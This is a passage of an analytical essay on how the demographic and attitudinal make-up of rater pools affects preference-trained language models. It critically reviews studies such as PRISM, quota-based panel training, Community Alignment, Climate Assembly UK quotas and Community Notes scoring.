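Reliability here is the fraction of raters' disagreement about a text that reflects their stable judgements. Researchers could estimate it by asking the same raters to rate the same texts again after a delay.

Noise lowers all of these shares, but probably not by enough to explain why they are so low. If half the disagreement in every dataset were noise, the highest figure in the table would rise from about 15 to 29 percent and the figure for offensiveness from 4 to 8 percent. In D3CODE, where the ceiling is 6.2 percent, the true share could be 50 percent only if about seven eighths of all disagreement were noise.

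Noise can also make groups appear to differ. In POPQUORN, White raters' average scores for each comment correlated at 0.66 with scores from an earlier study, while the correlation for Black and Asian raters was only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens inferred that the earlier raters were probably White. But in a pool matched to the American population, about six White raters and one Black rater score a typical comment, and an average of six scores is much less noisy than a single score. Given how much raters in this dataset agree, one Black rater's scores would correlate at about 0.42 with the earlier scores even if Black and White raters had identical standards.

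Small groups can inflate the between-group share in the same way. If nine raters from four groups judge a text and group membership has no effect, the group averages will still differ by chance, and the apparent between-group share will average three eighths, or about 38 percent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this bias, and any such share calculated from a handful of ratings per text needs the same correction.

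Averaging over many people makes a weak group difference easier to see. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another find a text offensive. A developer who knows someone's group can guess that person's answer correctly only 60 percent of the time. But with 100 raters from each group, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points and is fairly clear. Demographic information can therefore be nearly useless for predicting individual answers and still help estimate group averages, if there are enough raters.

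Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked language models to predict ratings. Adding demographic profiles left accuracy for individuals at about 59 percent. But when they averaged the predictions for each text, adding profiles reduced the squared error in the estimated share of offended raters from 0.191 to about 0.13.

They attribute this to averaging, which cancels individual noise and reveals the demographic effect, but part of the gain may come simply from profiles making the model's answers vary. Without profiles, a model receives the same input for every rater and will tend to give the same answer for all of them. If 30 percent of raters are offended and the model answers "no" for everyone, its estimate of zero has a squared error of 0.09. Profiles that made it answer "yes" for an arbitrary 20 percent of raters would cut this to 0.01, even if they gave it no information about the groups. Giving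 the models shuffled profiles would show how much of the improvement depends on real demographic knowledge.

### Language models as substitutes for a group's raters

If groups differ only slightly, a model that imitates a group can easily exaggerate the difference. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 openly available language models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Each model predicted how ratings would be spread over a five-point scale, first with no information about the rater and then from the viewpoint of a group such as women or Black people. The researchers compared the predictions with group members' actual ratings.

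Without a profile of the rater, the models matched White raters better than they matched Black or Asian raters, and college graduates better than people with less education. Some of the racial gap was noise, since it shrank when each group had the same number of raters per text.

Asking models to judge as a member of a demographic group did not reliably correct the gap between their scores and that group's ratings. Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.052 above average, but asking models trained to follow instructions to judge as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but a female profile raised the models' scores by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters scored below average, while an Asian profile raised the models' scores.

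Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that demographic profiles lead models to reproduce expectations about a group rather than its members' judgements. When the instruction-following models rated offensiveness, their ratings were further from Black raters' judgements with a profile for Black raters than with no profile. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones did. The researchers therefore advise against using demographic prompts instead of recruiting people from those groups.

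## What happens to a model when the make-up of its rater pool changes

Demographic groups differ only slightly in most of their ratings, but training combines thousands of ratings, so small differences could add up to a noticeably different model. A few research teams have tested this by changing the rater pool and comparing the resulting models. The main difficulty is changing the raters without changing anything else.

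### Letting different samples choose a model

The simplest test is to have different samples of people choose among existing models, without training any. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. They aimed for at least 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though some imbalance remained. Participants started conversations on topics of their choice. Up to four of 21 models replied, and participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

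The researchers then simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone, picking the model their members had rated highest on average. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from a whole national sample, while others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. The researchers measured how well the chosen model suited the whole sample and the people outside each restricted group, using the model's average rating and how often people had preferred its replies to the others they saw.

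Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited people badly. Panels drawn from a single group also tended to leave people outside that group worse off. In the American sample, for example, a panel of 100 men made a worse choice for the whole population than a panel of 100 people of all genders.

The panels of white people were an exception. They appeared to serve the American sample as a whole better than representative panels of the same size, but they served non-white people worse. Kirk and colleagues present this as an average concealing harm to a minority. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose 70 percent of a population is white. White people rate model A an average of 4 points above model B, and everyone else rates B an average of 4 points above A. Across the whole population, A is then rated 1.6 points higher on average. If a panel of 100 typically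 misjudges the gap by 3 points, a representative panel will choose A about 70 percent of the time. A white panel will choose A about 91 percent of the time, and so do better for the average person, because it leaves out the people who prefer B.

In this example, the minority gains from a representative panel only because a panel of 100 is often wrong about the average. A representative panel of 10,000 would almost always choose A, giving the minority the same model as a white panel would.

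The simulation probably overstates how well large panels do, because their members came from the same few hundred people whose satisfaction the researchers measured. A panel of 100 is a sizeable part of that sample, so the results partly measure how satisfied the panel's members are with their own choices.

The most popular model in the American sample was chosen 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside up to three others. Picking one of four at random would give 25 percent. Even a perfect sample of Americans would therefore select a model that many of them had not preferred. This doesn't mean that 55 percent of Americans would be unhappy with it, because the measure counts a near-tie as a full loss, and the same person may prefer one model for a recipe and another for a question about immigration.

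Changing the raters can also change the questions asked. In PRISM, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. Kirk and colleagues found that about 11 percent of the links they tested between identity and topic were significant, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance. A model trained on a different pool may therefore behave differently because its training covered different topics, even if the groups judge the same answers alike.

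PRISM is too small to show reliably which groups prefer which models, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is a much larger study by researchers at Prolific, which sells access to demographically selected participants and so has an interest in the result. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. Each participant talked to two unnamed models at once and then chose the better one or declared a tie.

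Age divided participants the most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did best with older people.

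A pool of young Americans would thus have ranked a different model first than a pool of older Americans, even though demographic traits barely predict individual ratings. But ranks exaggerate small differences between models that are nearly tied, as many in the lower part of this ranking were.

### Training on a demographically matched panel

Sana and colleagues trained models on the ratings of a panel matched to American adults. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, uses quotas on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They drew the panel from the PRISM raters, and 145 people was the largest panel that could meet all the quotas. Many different panels of 145 would meet them, so their software sets up a lottery among those panels. It maximizes the lowest chance of selection that any rater has, then the second lowest, and so on.

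They drew one panel from this lottery and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. They also trained a model on everyone's comparisons, weighting each rater by their chance of selection:

weighted loss = (1/k) Σ πᵢLᵢ

Here k is the size of the panel, πᵢ is rater i's chance of being drawn, and Lᵢ is the average loss over that rater's comparisons. The average chance is 145 in 1,394, or about 10 percent, so a rater with a 50 percent chance counts about five times as much as the average rater. Sana and colleagues prove that this weighted loss equals the panel's loss averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. Weighting therefore has the same objective, on average, as drawing a panel, but it doesn't discard most of the data.

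For comparison, they trained one model on the full pool without weighting and another on PRISM's own census-matched American sample. All the models started from Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had not yet been tuned to follow instructions.

The test used the 75 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers shown in a different order each time. The table shows how many of the other four models each model ranked above on average. The number of passes through the data is calculated from the length of training.

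| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data, approximate | Rivals beaten, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference tuning | None | None | None | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the unweighted full-pool model, the panel's model won 61.8 percent of the time and the weighted model won 52.0 percent. The panel's model also beat the one trained on PRISM's American sample 57.6 percent of the time. The order was the same in smaller models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and the gaps grew with model size. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters make a model better reflect the values of a representative public.

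The experiment shows that the choice of training data changed the models in a way GPT-5.2 could detect. It provides much weaker evidence that demographic matching caused the improvement, mainly because the paper and its appendix report no model trained on 145 raters drawn at random from the same pool. That would be the most informative comparison, since such a model would have had the same small amount of data and the same number of passes through it, but no quotas. If models trained on random panels also beat the full-pool model about 60 percent of the time, quotas would have added almost nothing.

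Repetition may explain the ranking in the table, because the models trained on the fewest comparisons, with the most repetition, did best. Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining the two small-sample models for fewer steps, so that their parameters changed about as much as those of the full-pool models. The order stayed the same, and the panel's model still beat an average of 2.44 rivals. This makes repetition a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because even the shorter training went through the panel's data about 12 times.

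The experiment also used only one panel. The margins of error, such as 60.2 to 63.4 percent for the panel's win rate over the full pool, allow for chance in the test questions but not in which raters were drawn. Another panel that met the same quotas might have done much better or worse. Repeating the experiment with smaller models doesn't show how much the results vary between panels, and neither does the agreement among six methods of combining the rankings, since all six used the same rankings.

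The weighted model is probably a better guide to the effect of demographic matching. It trained on the same comparisons as the unweighted model, about the same number of times, and its training target was the average over all possible panels. It won only 52 percent of the time. A model trained on an average target may not perform like the average of many separately trained models, but the gap between 52 and 62 percent suggests that much of the panel's lead came from something other than its demographics.

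Some of the weighted model's lead may have other causes too. Each comparison counted equally in the unweighted model, but not in the weighted one, so people who supplied more comparisons had more influence on the unweighted model. The effect is probably small in PRISM, where most people had a similar number of conversations, but even a small effect could matter when the lead is only two points. GPT-5.2 also chose the longer of two answers 53.7 percent of the time. That bias alone would explain the lead only if the weighted model's answers were longer in about three quarters of the comparisons.

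The panel was also less American than one would expect from its quotas. Only 56 of its 145 members had taken part from the United States, and 27 came from the United Kingdom. Desmet and colleagues found that values differ more between countries than between ethnic groups within them, so the panel's mix of countries could matter more than a mismatch on any of the seven attributes.

Despite this, the panel's model followed the American principles better than the model trained on PRISM's American sample. If the panel's advantage came from conveying American values, the American sample should have done at least as well. Sana and colleagues suggest that their lottery protects people with rare combinations of traits and treats demographically identical people equally, but these properties hold over many draws and don't explain why the one panel it produced did better. A more plausible demographic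 explanation is that the panel matched four more traits than PRISM's sample did, though matching could not correct for which members of each group volunteer on Prolific.

The principles are also a limited test of whether a model reflects the public's values. They came from another online sample matched partly on demographics. If people who join online panels share values that the rest of the public lacks, a model trained on one panel could fit the principles written by another without reflecting the public's values. The selection process also favoured statements popular in both of the project's opinion groups. Many people from other countries would endorse the resulting principles too, so a model's success at following them may be better evidence that it is a good assistant than that it reflects any particular public's values.

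GPT-5.2 ranked each set of answers five times, and its rankings agreed closely. This shows only that it judged consistently, and people from the groups in question might have ranked the answers differently. The clearest test would be to ask a new random sample of Americans which of the trained models' answers they prefer.

### Training on one group at a time

Training a model on one group's ratings alone is a more direct way to find out whether those ratings affect it. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions related to gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (how well the answer recognised the user's feelings).

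The groups' ratings differed, but by less than the paper's summary implies. According to the summary, men rated answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio, so it means that men had 18 percent lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, not that their scores were 18 percent lower. With equal numbers of men and women, a gap of that size accounts for roughly 0.3 percent of the variation between raters. Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, a gap that accounts for about half a percent of the variation.

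Ali and colleagues then took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair and trained a separate model on each group's ratings. They repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. They also varied technical choices such as the training method, comparing direct preference optimization (DPO), which Sana and colleagues also used, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1 and classified the answer as emotionally aware or not. The table compares the effects.

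| Change in training | Quality measured | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point ratings instead of yes-or-no ratings | Toxicity | 0.044 lower |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 lower |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
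| White people's ratings instead of Black people's | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| DPO instead of GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 higher |

For toxicity, the raters' gender mattered less than any of the technical choices. Replacing all the men in a pool with women would have reduced toxicity less than half as much as replacing majority votes with the full set of ratings. But for emotional awareness, the group differences were almost as large as the difference between training methods. They were also large compared with the total benefit of training, which was only 0.083 for a model trained on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness.

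The result for majority voting matters most to small groups, because a vote can erase their ratings. Voting may do worse partly because it loses data, reducing about three ratings per answer to one. Keeping one arbitrary rating per answer did about as badly, which fits this explanation. But averaging also leaves one score per answer, and it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. The way a developer combines ratings therefore seems to matter, as well as how many it keeps. Using only answers on which all raters agreed worked worst, reducing toxicity by 0.039, compared with 0.242 for the full set.

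Like the panel experiment, this one has no random comparison. Ali and colleagues do not report splitting raters into two groups at random and training a model on each, which would have shown how much two models differ by chance. All seven starting models learned from the same people's ratings, so their results confirm that these particular ratings had an effect, but not that ratings from another sample of women and men would have the same effect. The study had only 138 Black participants, who supplied 690 ratings of each quality, and a different set of volunteers could have given noticeably different ratings.

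Members of each group also disagreed a good deal among themselves. On a standard measure of agreement about toxicity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, women and men both scored 0.38, White raters 0.35 and Black raters 0.44. The behaviour of the model trained on women's ratings therefore reflects whatever tendency remained after the women's differences partly cancelled out.

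It is also unclear whether each model represented its group. Ali and colleagues describe higher emotional awareness as an improvement, but the scores come from GPT-4o-mini, whose scoring they had checked against two experts on 50 answers. Black participants saw emotional awareness in answers where white participants did not, so a model trained on their ratings may have learned to show it in ways that GPT-4o-mini does not detect. Nobody asked Black participants whether they preferred the model trained on Black raters' judgements, or women whether they preferred the one trained on women's. The study therefore shows that different groups' ratings can produce different models, but not that a model trained on a group's own ratings serves that group better.

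### When the candidate answers are too alike

Raters can teach a model their values only if the answers they compare express different values. Suppose a developer shows members of the hypothetical town's religious minority two answers that both joke about their scripture. Those who wanted the chatbot to refuse can pick only the less objectionable joke, so the developer doesn't learn that they wanted a refusal.

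Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this is a common problem. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using national samples matched on age, gender, education and region. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as for travel advice or writing help. The researchers wrote or selected three of the answers to differ along one of several value dimensions. They focused on two from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

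People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, though some of that variation is noise because each person's score averages only a handful of choices. The 21 language models the researchers tested varied far less. In English, almost all of the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 percent of people's scores. Developers usually produce the answers for raters by sampling repeatedly from models like these. When the researchers sampled four answers to a request, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average.

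They next tested whether a model could learn values from such answers at all. They took the opening messages from PRISM and replaced the human raters with GPT-4o, which always chose the answer that better expressed a particular value, such as traditional values, as if every rater in the pool wanted the same thing. Yet fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, hardly moved a model towards the chosen value, and the tuned model beat the untuned one only about half the time.

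Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one sort of answer makes similar ones less likely. Models fine-tuned with these answers won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The same AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, and it misjudged about 14 percent of hand-labelled comparisons for one dimension and 22 percent for the other. But using the same judge for both tasks should have made learning look easier, so it does not explain why models learned so little from PRISM's original answers.

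If even a unanimous pool has little effect on a model, changing the pool's demographics will usually have less. Suppose a fifth of raters prefer traditional answers, and each rater judges a separate set of four answers. Out of 1,000 sets, 150 will contain a traditional answer, and about 30 of those will be judged by a rater who prefers it. Asking the model for diverse answers raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 percent, which would increase those 30 sets to 120. To get 120 with the original answers, the developer would need a pool in which 80 percent of raters preferred traditional answers.

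Sana and colleagues trained on PRISM's original answers, so the model trained on their panel's ratings probably did not do better because it learned traditional or secular values. It could still have learned other preferences, such as for a particular tone. Ali and colleagues, by contrast, produced their answers by telling a model to respond from several standpoints, including those of a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy and an empathetic person. Their raters had clearly different answers to judge, which may be why the groups' ratings had a measurable effect.

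It may also help explain a result from Petrova and colleagues. When participants compared two models on trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of the comparisons were ties, compared with 10 percent when they chose an overall winner. Participants may have seen no ethical difference between the models, or their conversations may not have raised an ethical question.

Zhang and colleagues used their technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary answer. The dataset includes a subset of raters for each country that is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests.

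Because of that overlap, researchers could run the missing experiments by training models on balanced panels and on random panels of the same size, using answers that differ in the values they express, and redrawing the panels many times. PRISM would give a less controlled comparison because its raters mostly judged answers to their own questions.

When a model is asked for diverse answers, the values included depend on the model. Even with the new technique, about 40 percent of the sets contained no traditional answer, and the views of a small community may not appear in any. Such gaps would be less likely if raters could add their own answers, as participants in the Collective Constitutional AI project could add statements.

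## Choosing raters by their attitudes instead

A developer that wants the views in a rater pool to match the public's can select raters by their views instead of relying on age, sex and ethnicity to produce the right mix. It can ask volunteers what they think and set quotas on the answers, or infer their views from their past ratings or votes. It can also take the inferred views into account after recruitment, when it combines the ratings.

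### Quotas on stated attitudes

Climate Assembly UK is a well-documented use of an attitude quota. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned it to recommend how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions, and its 108 members met over six weekends in 2020. Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* reports that the organisers posted 30,000 invitations, four fifths to addresses drawn at random from the whole country and the rest to its most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. About 1,750 people offered to take part and answered questions about themselves, including how concerned they were about climate change. A computer then chose 110 of them by lottery, subject to quotas on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change.

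The census has no question about climate change, so the organisers took the target for their quota from an Ipsos MORI poll of the public in July 2019.

| Concern about climate change | Public, 2019 poll | Assembly members |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 52% | 49% |
| Fairly concerned | 33% | 32% |
| Not very concerned | 9% | 15% |
| Not at all concerned | 5% | 3% |

Together, the people with little or no concern got about three more places than their share of the public would have given them, partly in case some dropped out, as Climate Assembly UK explains on its website. But the "not at all concerned" had only three members, when their share would have given them five or six.

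Demographic quotas would probably not have produced this balance. Elstub, Carrick and Allan, in *After Climate Assembly UK*, report that members' concern at the start had no significant relationship with their age, gender, ethnicity, education or whether they lived in an urban or rural area. Only 99 members' answers were available, so the survey could have missed weak relationships. The official evaluation, *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK* (Elstub, Farrell and colleagues, 2021), recommended sampling by attitude for citizens' assemblies in general.

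### One quota for one attitude

The simulated panels in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* provide a cleaner test, because those with a quota on climate concern and those without one came from the same 1,151 people. The researchers drew 250 panels of each kind, with 40 people per panel. For each panel, they calculated what share of seats would have to go to people with a different level of concern to make the panel match the pool.

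| Quotas | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 9.5% | 3.8 |
| Demographic traits and party | 9.1% | 3.6 |
| Demographic traits, party and climate concern | 3.5% | 1.4 |

The quota on concern itself produced almost all of the 62 percent cut in error. Some error remained because the quotas could miss their targets by one seat and because seats can't be divided. Meeting every target exactly would still have left an error of about half a seat.

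Matching on party did almost nothing to reduce the error, although British parties differ widely on the climate. In the pool, 69 percent of Green supporters were very concerned, compared with 15 percent of Reform UK supporters. But fewer than a third of the people supported either party, and supporters of most other parties were divided. The association between party and concern was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so roughly 7 percent of the variation in concern lay between parties. By the variance formula for quotas, matching on party should then reduce the typical error by 3 or 4 percent, and the simulated reduction was 3 percent.

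The researchers repeated the test with panels of 20, 60 and 80 and with stricter and looser quotas. Demographic quotas sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, whether or not they included party, while the quota on concern helped every time. But the researchers compared each panel with the pool it came from, not with the British public, so the test only measures how well quotas reduce chance error. Demographic quotas could still be useful when the mix of volunteers differs from that of the public.

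A party quota is close to an attitude quota, so its failure here suggests that attitude quotas could fail too. A quota on one attitude may do little to make raters representative on others. A quota on climate concern makes sense if raters will judge only answers about climate policy. But most raters judge answers on many subjects, and concern about the climate is probably a poor predictor of whether someone wants a chatbot to be blunt with grieving people. A developer could add a quota for each subject, but the number of combinations would become unmanageable, as it does with demographic traits.

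### Whom people would choose to represent them

The same researchers asked people in the United Kingdom to choose between pairs of invented assembly members. For most traits, each candidate had an even chance of matching the respondent, so they could measure how much less likely a candidate was to be chosen when any one trait didn't match.

In a general-purpose assembly, a mismatch on party counted most against a candidate. In a climate assembly, a mismatch on climate concern counted most if respondents could not see the candidates' parties. When they could see both, party mattered more than concern, but concern still mattered more than any demographic trait. Respondents made these choices even though the question defined a good representative as someone with a similar "background, experiences, and concerns", which should have encouraged them to think about demographics.

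Demographic similarity still mattered, more to some people than to others. For a general-purpose assembly, women were 12 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate of a different gender, and men 5 points less likely. People aged 16 to 29 were 21 points less likely to choose a candidate from another age group. A simple model based on how closely candidates matched a respondent on the seven demographic traits predicted 60.2 percent of choices. Adding party and climate concern raised this to 68.7 percent, so much of what people look for in a representative was not among these traits. When the researchers asked what else would help, respondents most often mentioned how a person deliberates, such as whether they listen and keep an open mind.

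People do not always want a representative exactly like themselves. Very concerned respondents strongly preferred very concerned candidates, but fairly concerned respondents had no comparable objection to candidates more concerned than they were. One respondent doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability should count when choosing a personal representative, but still wanted an assembly to include people from these groups. This respondent was distinguishing between representing someone's views and including people fairly. However, respondents were choosing individuals and might have judged a whole panel differently.

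### Grouping raters by their past ratings

A developer can look at how people rate instead of asking about their attitudes. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) summarises each rater's past ratings in a value profile, a short written description of what the rater seems to care about. One language model writes the profile from a sample of the person's ratings, and a second uses the profile to predict how that person will rate new items. If the profile describes a high tolerance for swearing, for example, the second model should predict fewer "offensive" labels.

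The researchers measured how useful a description is by comparing the second model's average loss with and without it. The loss for one rating is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rating the person chose.

usable information = loss without the description − loss with it

They then divided the usable information in the profiles by the usable information in the past ratings. Suppose showing the model a person's past ratings cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.80, and showing only the profile cuts it to 0.85. The profile has then kept 75 percent of the usable information. In all four of the larger datasets, profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70 percent.

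Profiles were also more informative than demographic traits in four of the five datasets that recorded such traits. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of American political opinion whose demographic data included party. In the other four, even a full list of demographic traits generally gave a small and insignificant improvement. Two of those four results are less certain because they come from datasets with fewer than 10,000 ratings. One of the larger datasets had no demographic data, and its "raters" were written values, rights and duties rather than people, so the evidence about human raters in large datasets comes from three datasets.

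Sorensen and colleagues also used profiles to sort people into groups:

1. Take 100 profiles and have the second model predict how someone with each profile would rate every item.
2. For each person, calculate how badly each profile predicts the ratings that person has already given.
3. Search for the few profiles that, between them, predict everyone best.
4. Put each person, including anyone who joins later, in the group whose profile best predicts that person's past ratings.

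Dividing people into just two groups kept 60 percent of the usable information in DICES, the set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and 51 percent in OpinionQA. With eight groups, predictions were about as good as with an individual profile for each person. People in the other two larger datasets, on hate speech and moral judgements, did not fall into groups as clearly, but grouping still kept at least 20 percent of the information.

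In OpinionQA, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of liberals, a division that researchers could have found by asking people their politics. In DICES, splitting raters into four groups produced groups that cut across every demographic trait. Splitting them into two mainly separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from people who reacted strongly to it. A demographic quota would miss that difference, though part of it may come from how strictly people use a rating scale rather than from their values.

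A model can learn people's rating habits without a written description of them. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained a model on labels from 23 people, who had marked the moral values expressed in 35,108 tweets. Giving the model extra parameters for each person raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that takes proper account of rare labels, from 62.6 to 72.8. A simpler version, which learned only how readily each person used each label, reached 66.8, so about two fifths of the improvement could come from general labelling habits. Some pairs of raters had no tweets in common, so the raters can't be grouped by how often they agree. Value profiles avoid that problem because they describe each person separately.

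Asking people about their general morality is easier than collecting ratings, but their answers may not predict how they rate. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) gave 57 students, activists and researchers a standard moral questionnaire and asked them to judge comments about celebrities in trouble. The questionnaire answers sorted people into two groups, and the smaller group put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. Moral scores had no significant relationship with gender or age. Both groups rated the comments equally unacceptable on average, 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4, while women averaged 2.07 and men 1.96. The moral groups did differ on comments about particular celebrities, most of all Ellen DeGeneres, but only by about 0.2 points. With so few people, any of these small gaps could be due to chance, but the study gives no reason to assume that a values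 questionnaire will predict ratings better than gender does.

### Finding viewpoints in votes

Polis, the open-source platform used for the public votes in the Collective Constitutional AI project, finds groups of like-minded people while they vote. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, recording agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills the gaps with each statement's average. It then places everyone on a map whose axes are the two directions in which people's votes vary most. It groups people who are close together on the map, trying several numbers of groups and keeping the number that separates them most clearly.

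Nobody has to decide in advance which attitudes matter, but whoever writes the statements influences which divisions appear. A two-dimensional map also loses smaller disagreements. If a religious minority votes differently on three statements out of 275 and like everyone else on the rest, its members will be scattered across the map rather than form a group.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a related method. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, AI programs now write some too, and other users rate the notes. *Community Notes by X* explains that the system records "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and then fits a model of this form:

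rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous a rater is, fᵤ is the rater's position on a scale that runs roughly from left to right, and fₙ is the note's slant on the same scale. iₙ is how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms. The model estimates every term from the ratings alone, so raters don't have to state their politics. X displays a note only if iₙ is high enough. As R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* points out, this requires positive ratings from both sides rather than a simple majority.

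Suppose 80 raters are on the left, with a position of −1, and 20 are on the right, with a position of 1. Everyone on the left finds note A helpful and everyone on the right finds it unhelpful, so its average is 0.8. Note B gets an average of 0.7 from each side. If μ is 0.5 and raters are equally generous, the model explains A entirely by a slant of −0.5 and gives it an iₙ of 0. It gives B no slant and an iₙ of 0.2. A plain average would favour A, but Community Notes favours B, and would still do so if the pool were evenly balanced. (The real system also penalises large terms, so its scores would differ.)

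A developer could score chatbot answers in the same way, which would make the exact proportions of left-wing and right-wing raters less important. But this method rewards agreement, so a model trained on the scores would not reproduce the public's spread of values. The method could also fail small groups. If only members of a minority recognise a coded insult, their objection will look like bias or noise, and an answer containing the insult could still score well.

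The system has other weaknesses. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that it suppressed a substantial share of genuinely helpful notes and was very sensitive to biased raters. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model gives every rater equal influence once it has allowed for ideology, and proposes a version intended to need fewer ratings and resist manipulation better. X announced a trial of a new way to combine ratings in November 2025, after critics complained that notes appeared too slowly, according to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Outsiders can study such problems because X publishes the code and the ratings, which few AI developers do for their rater pools.

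### Objections to selecting by attitude

Whoever chooses which attitudes to balance can influence the result. A company could balance its pool on climate concern and never ask whether people think AI companies have too much influence. Demographic categories also involve choices, but a company can take them from the census instead of writing its own. To reduce its discretion over attitudes, the company could test many questions in a pilot, including some from outside critics, and publish in advance a rule for keeping those that predict ratings. It would still have to decide whether to include a question that does little to predict ratings but matters a great deal to the public.

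For many attitudes, nobody knows how common each view is in the population, so the choice of benchmark can matter more than the quota. In the 2026 simulations, the researchers matched panels to their own online pool and so reserved 15 of 40 seats for very concerned people. If they had used the 2019 poll behind Climate Assembly UK, they would have reserved 21. The two surveys were years apart, but the six-seat gap is larger than the two or three seats of error that the quota removed. A developer can commission a survey that puts its own screening questions to a random sample of the public. It could also ask that sample to rate a few chatbot answers, which would show how common each group of like-minded raters is in the public. The survey would cost money and have its own non-response problems.

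People may also misreport their views to get in, just as some misreport demographic traits, and organisers can't verify an opinion the way they can verify age with documents. They can mix the screening question with others and not reveal which answers they need. Computer scientists have also designed selection lotteries that are harder to manipulate. Expelling people whose ratings don't fit their stated views would force everyone with a given attitude to rate alike, which is the same mistake as expecting all members of a demographic group to agree.

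Attitudes sometimes change before the work begins. About 81 percent of Climate Assembly UK's members were very or fairly concerned about climate change at recruitment, compared with 88 percent in a survey on the first evening. Some may have read about the subject in between, some may have given a different answer to improve their chances of being selected, and a few did not take the survey. In their evaluation, Elstub and colleagues recommend telling people as little as possible about the topic during recruitment, to stop them researching it and to avoid attracting enthusiasts.

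The members' attitudes continued to change. In follow-up surveys by Elstub and colleagues, 46 percent of members were very concerned at the start, 56 percent at the end and 74 percent in September 2022. Among the public, the figure rose only from 52 to 54 percent between 2019 and 2022. Answers to the last survey were available from only 62 members, but the researchers think drop-outs are unlikely to explain the rise. An assembly is supposed to change minds, so this does not count against it. The change would probably be smaller for raters, who usually work alone and hear no expert witnesses. Still, a developer that keeps raters for months should repeat the screening questions and adjust the weights if the raters' answers have changed.

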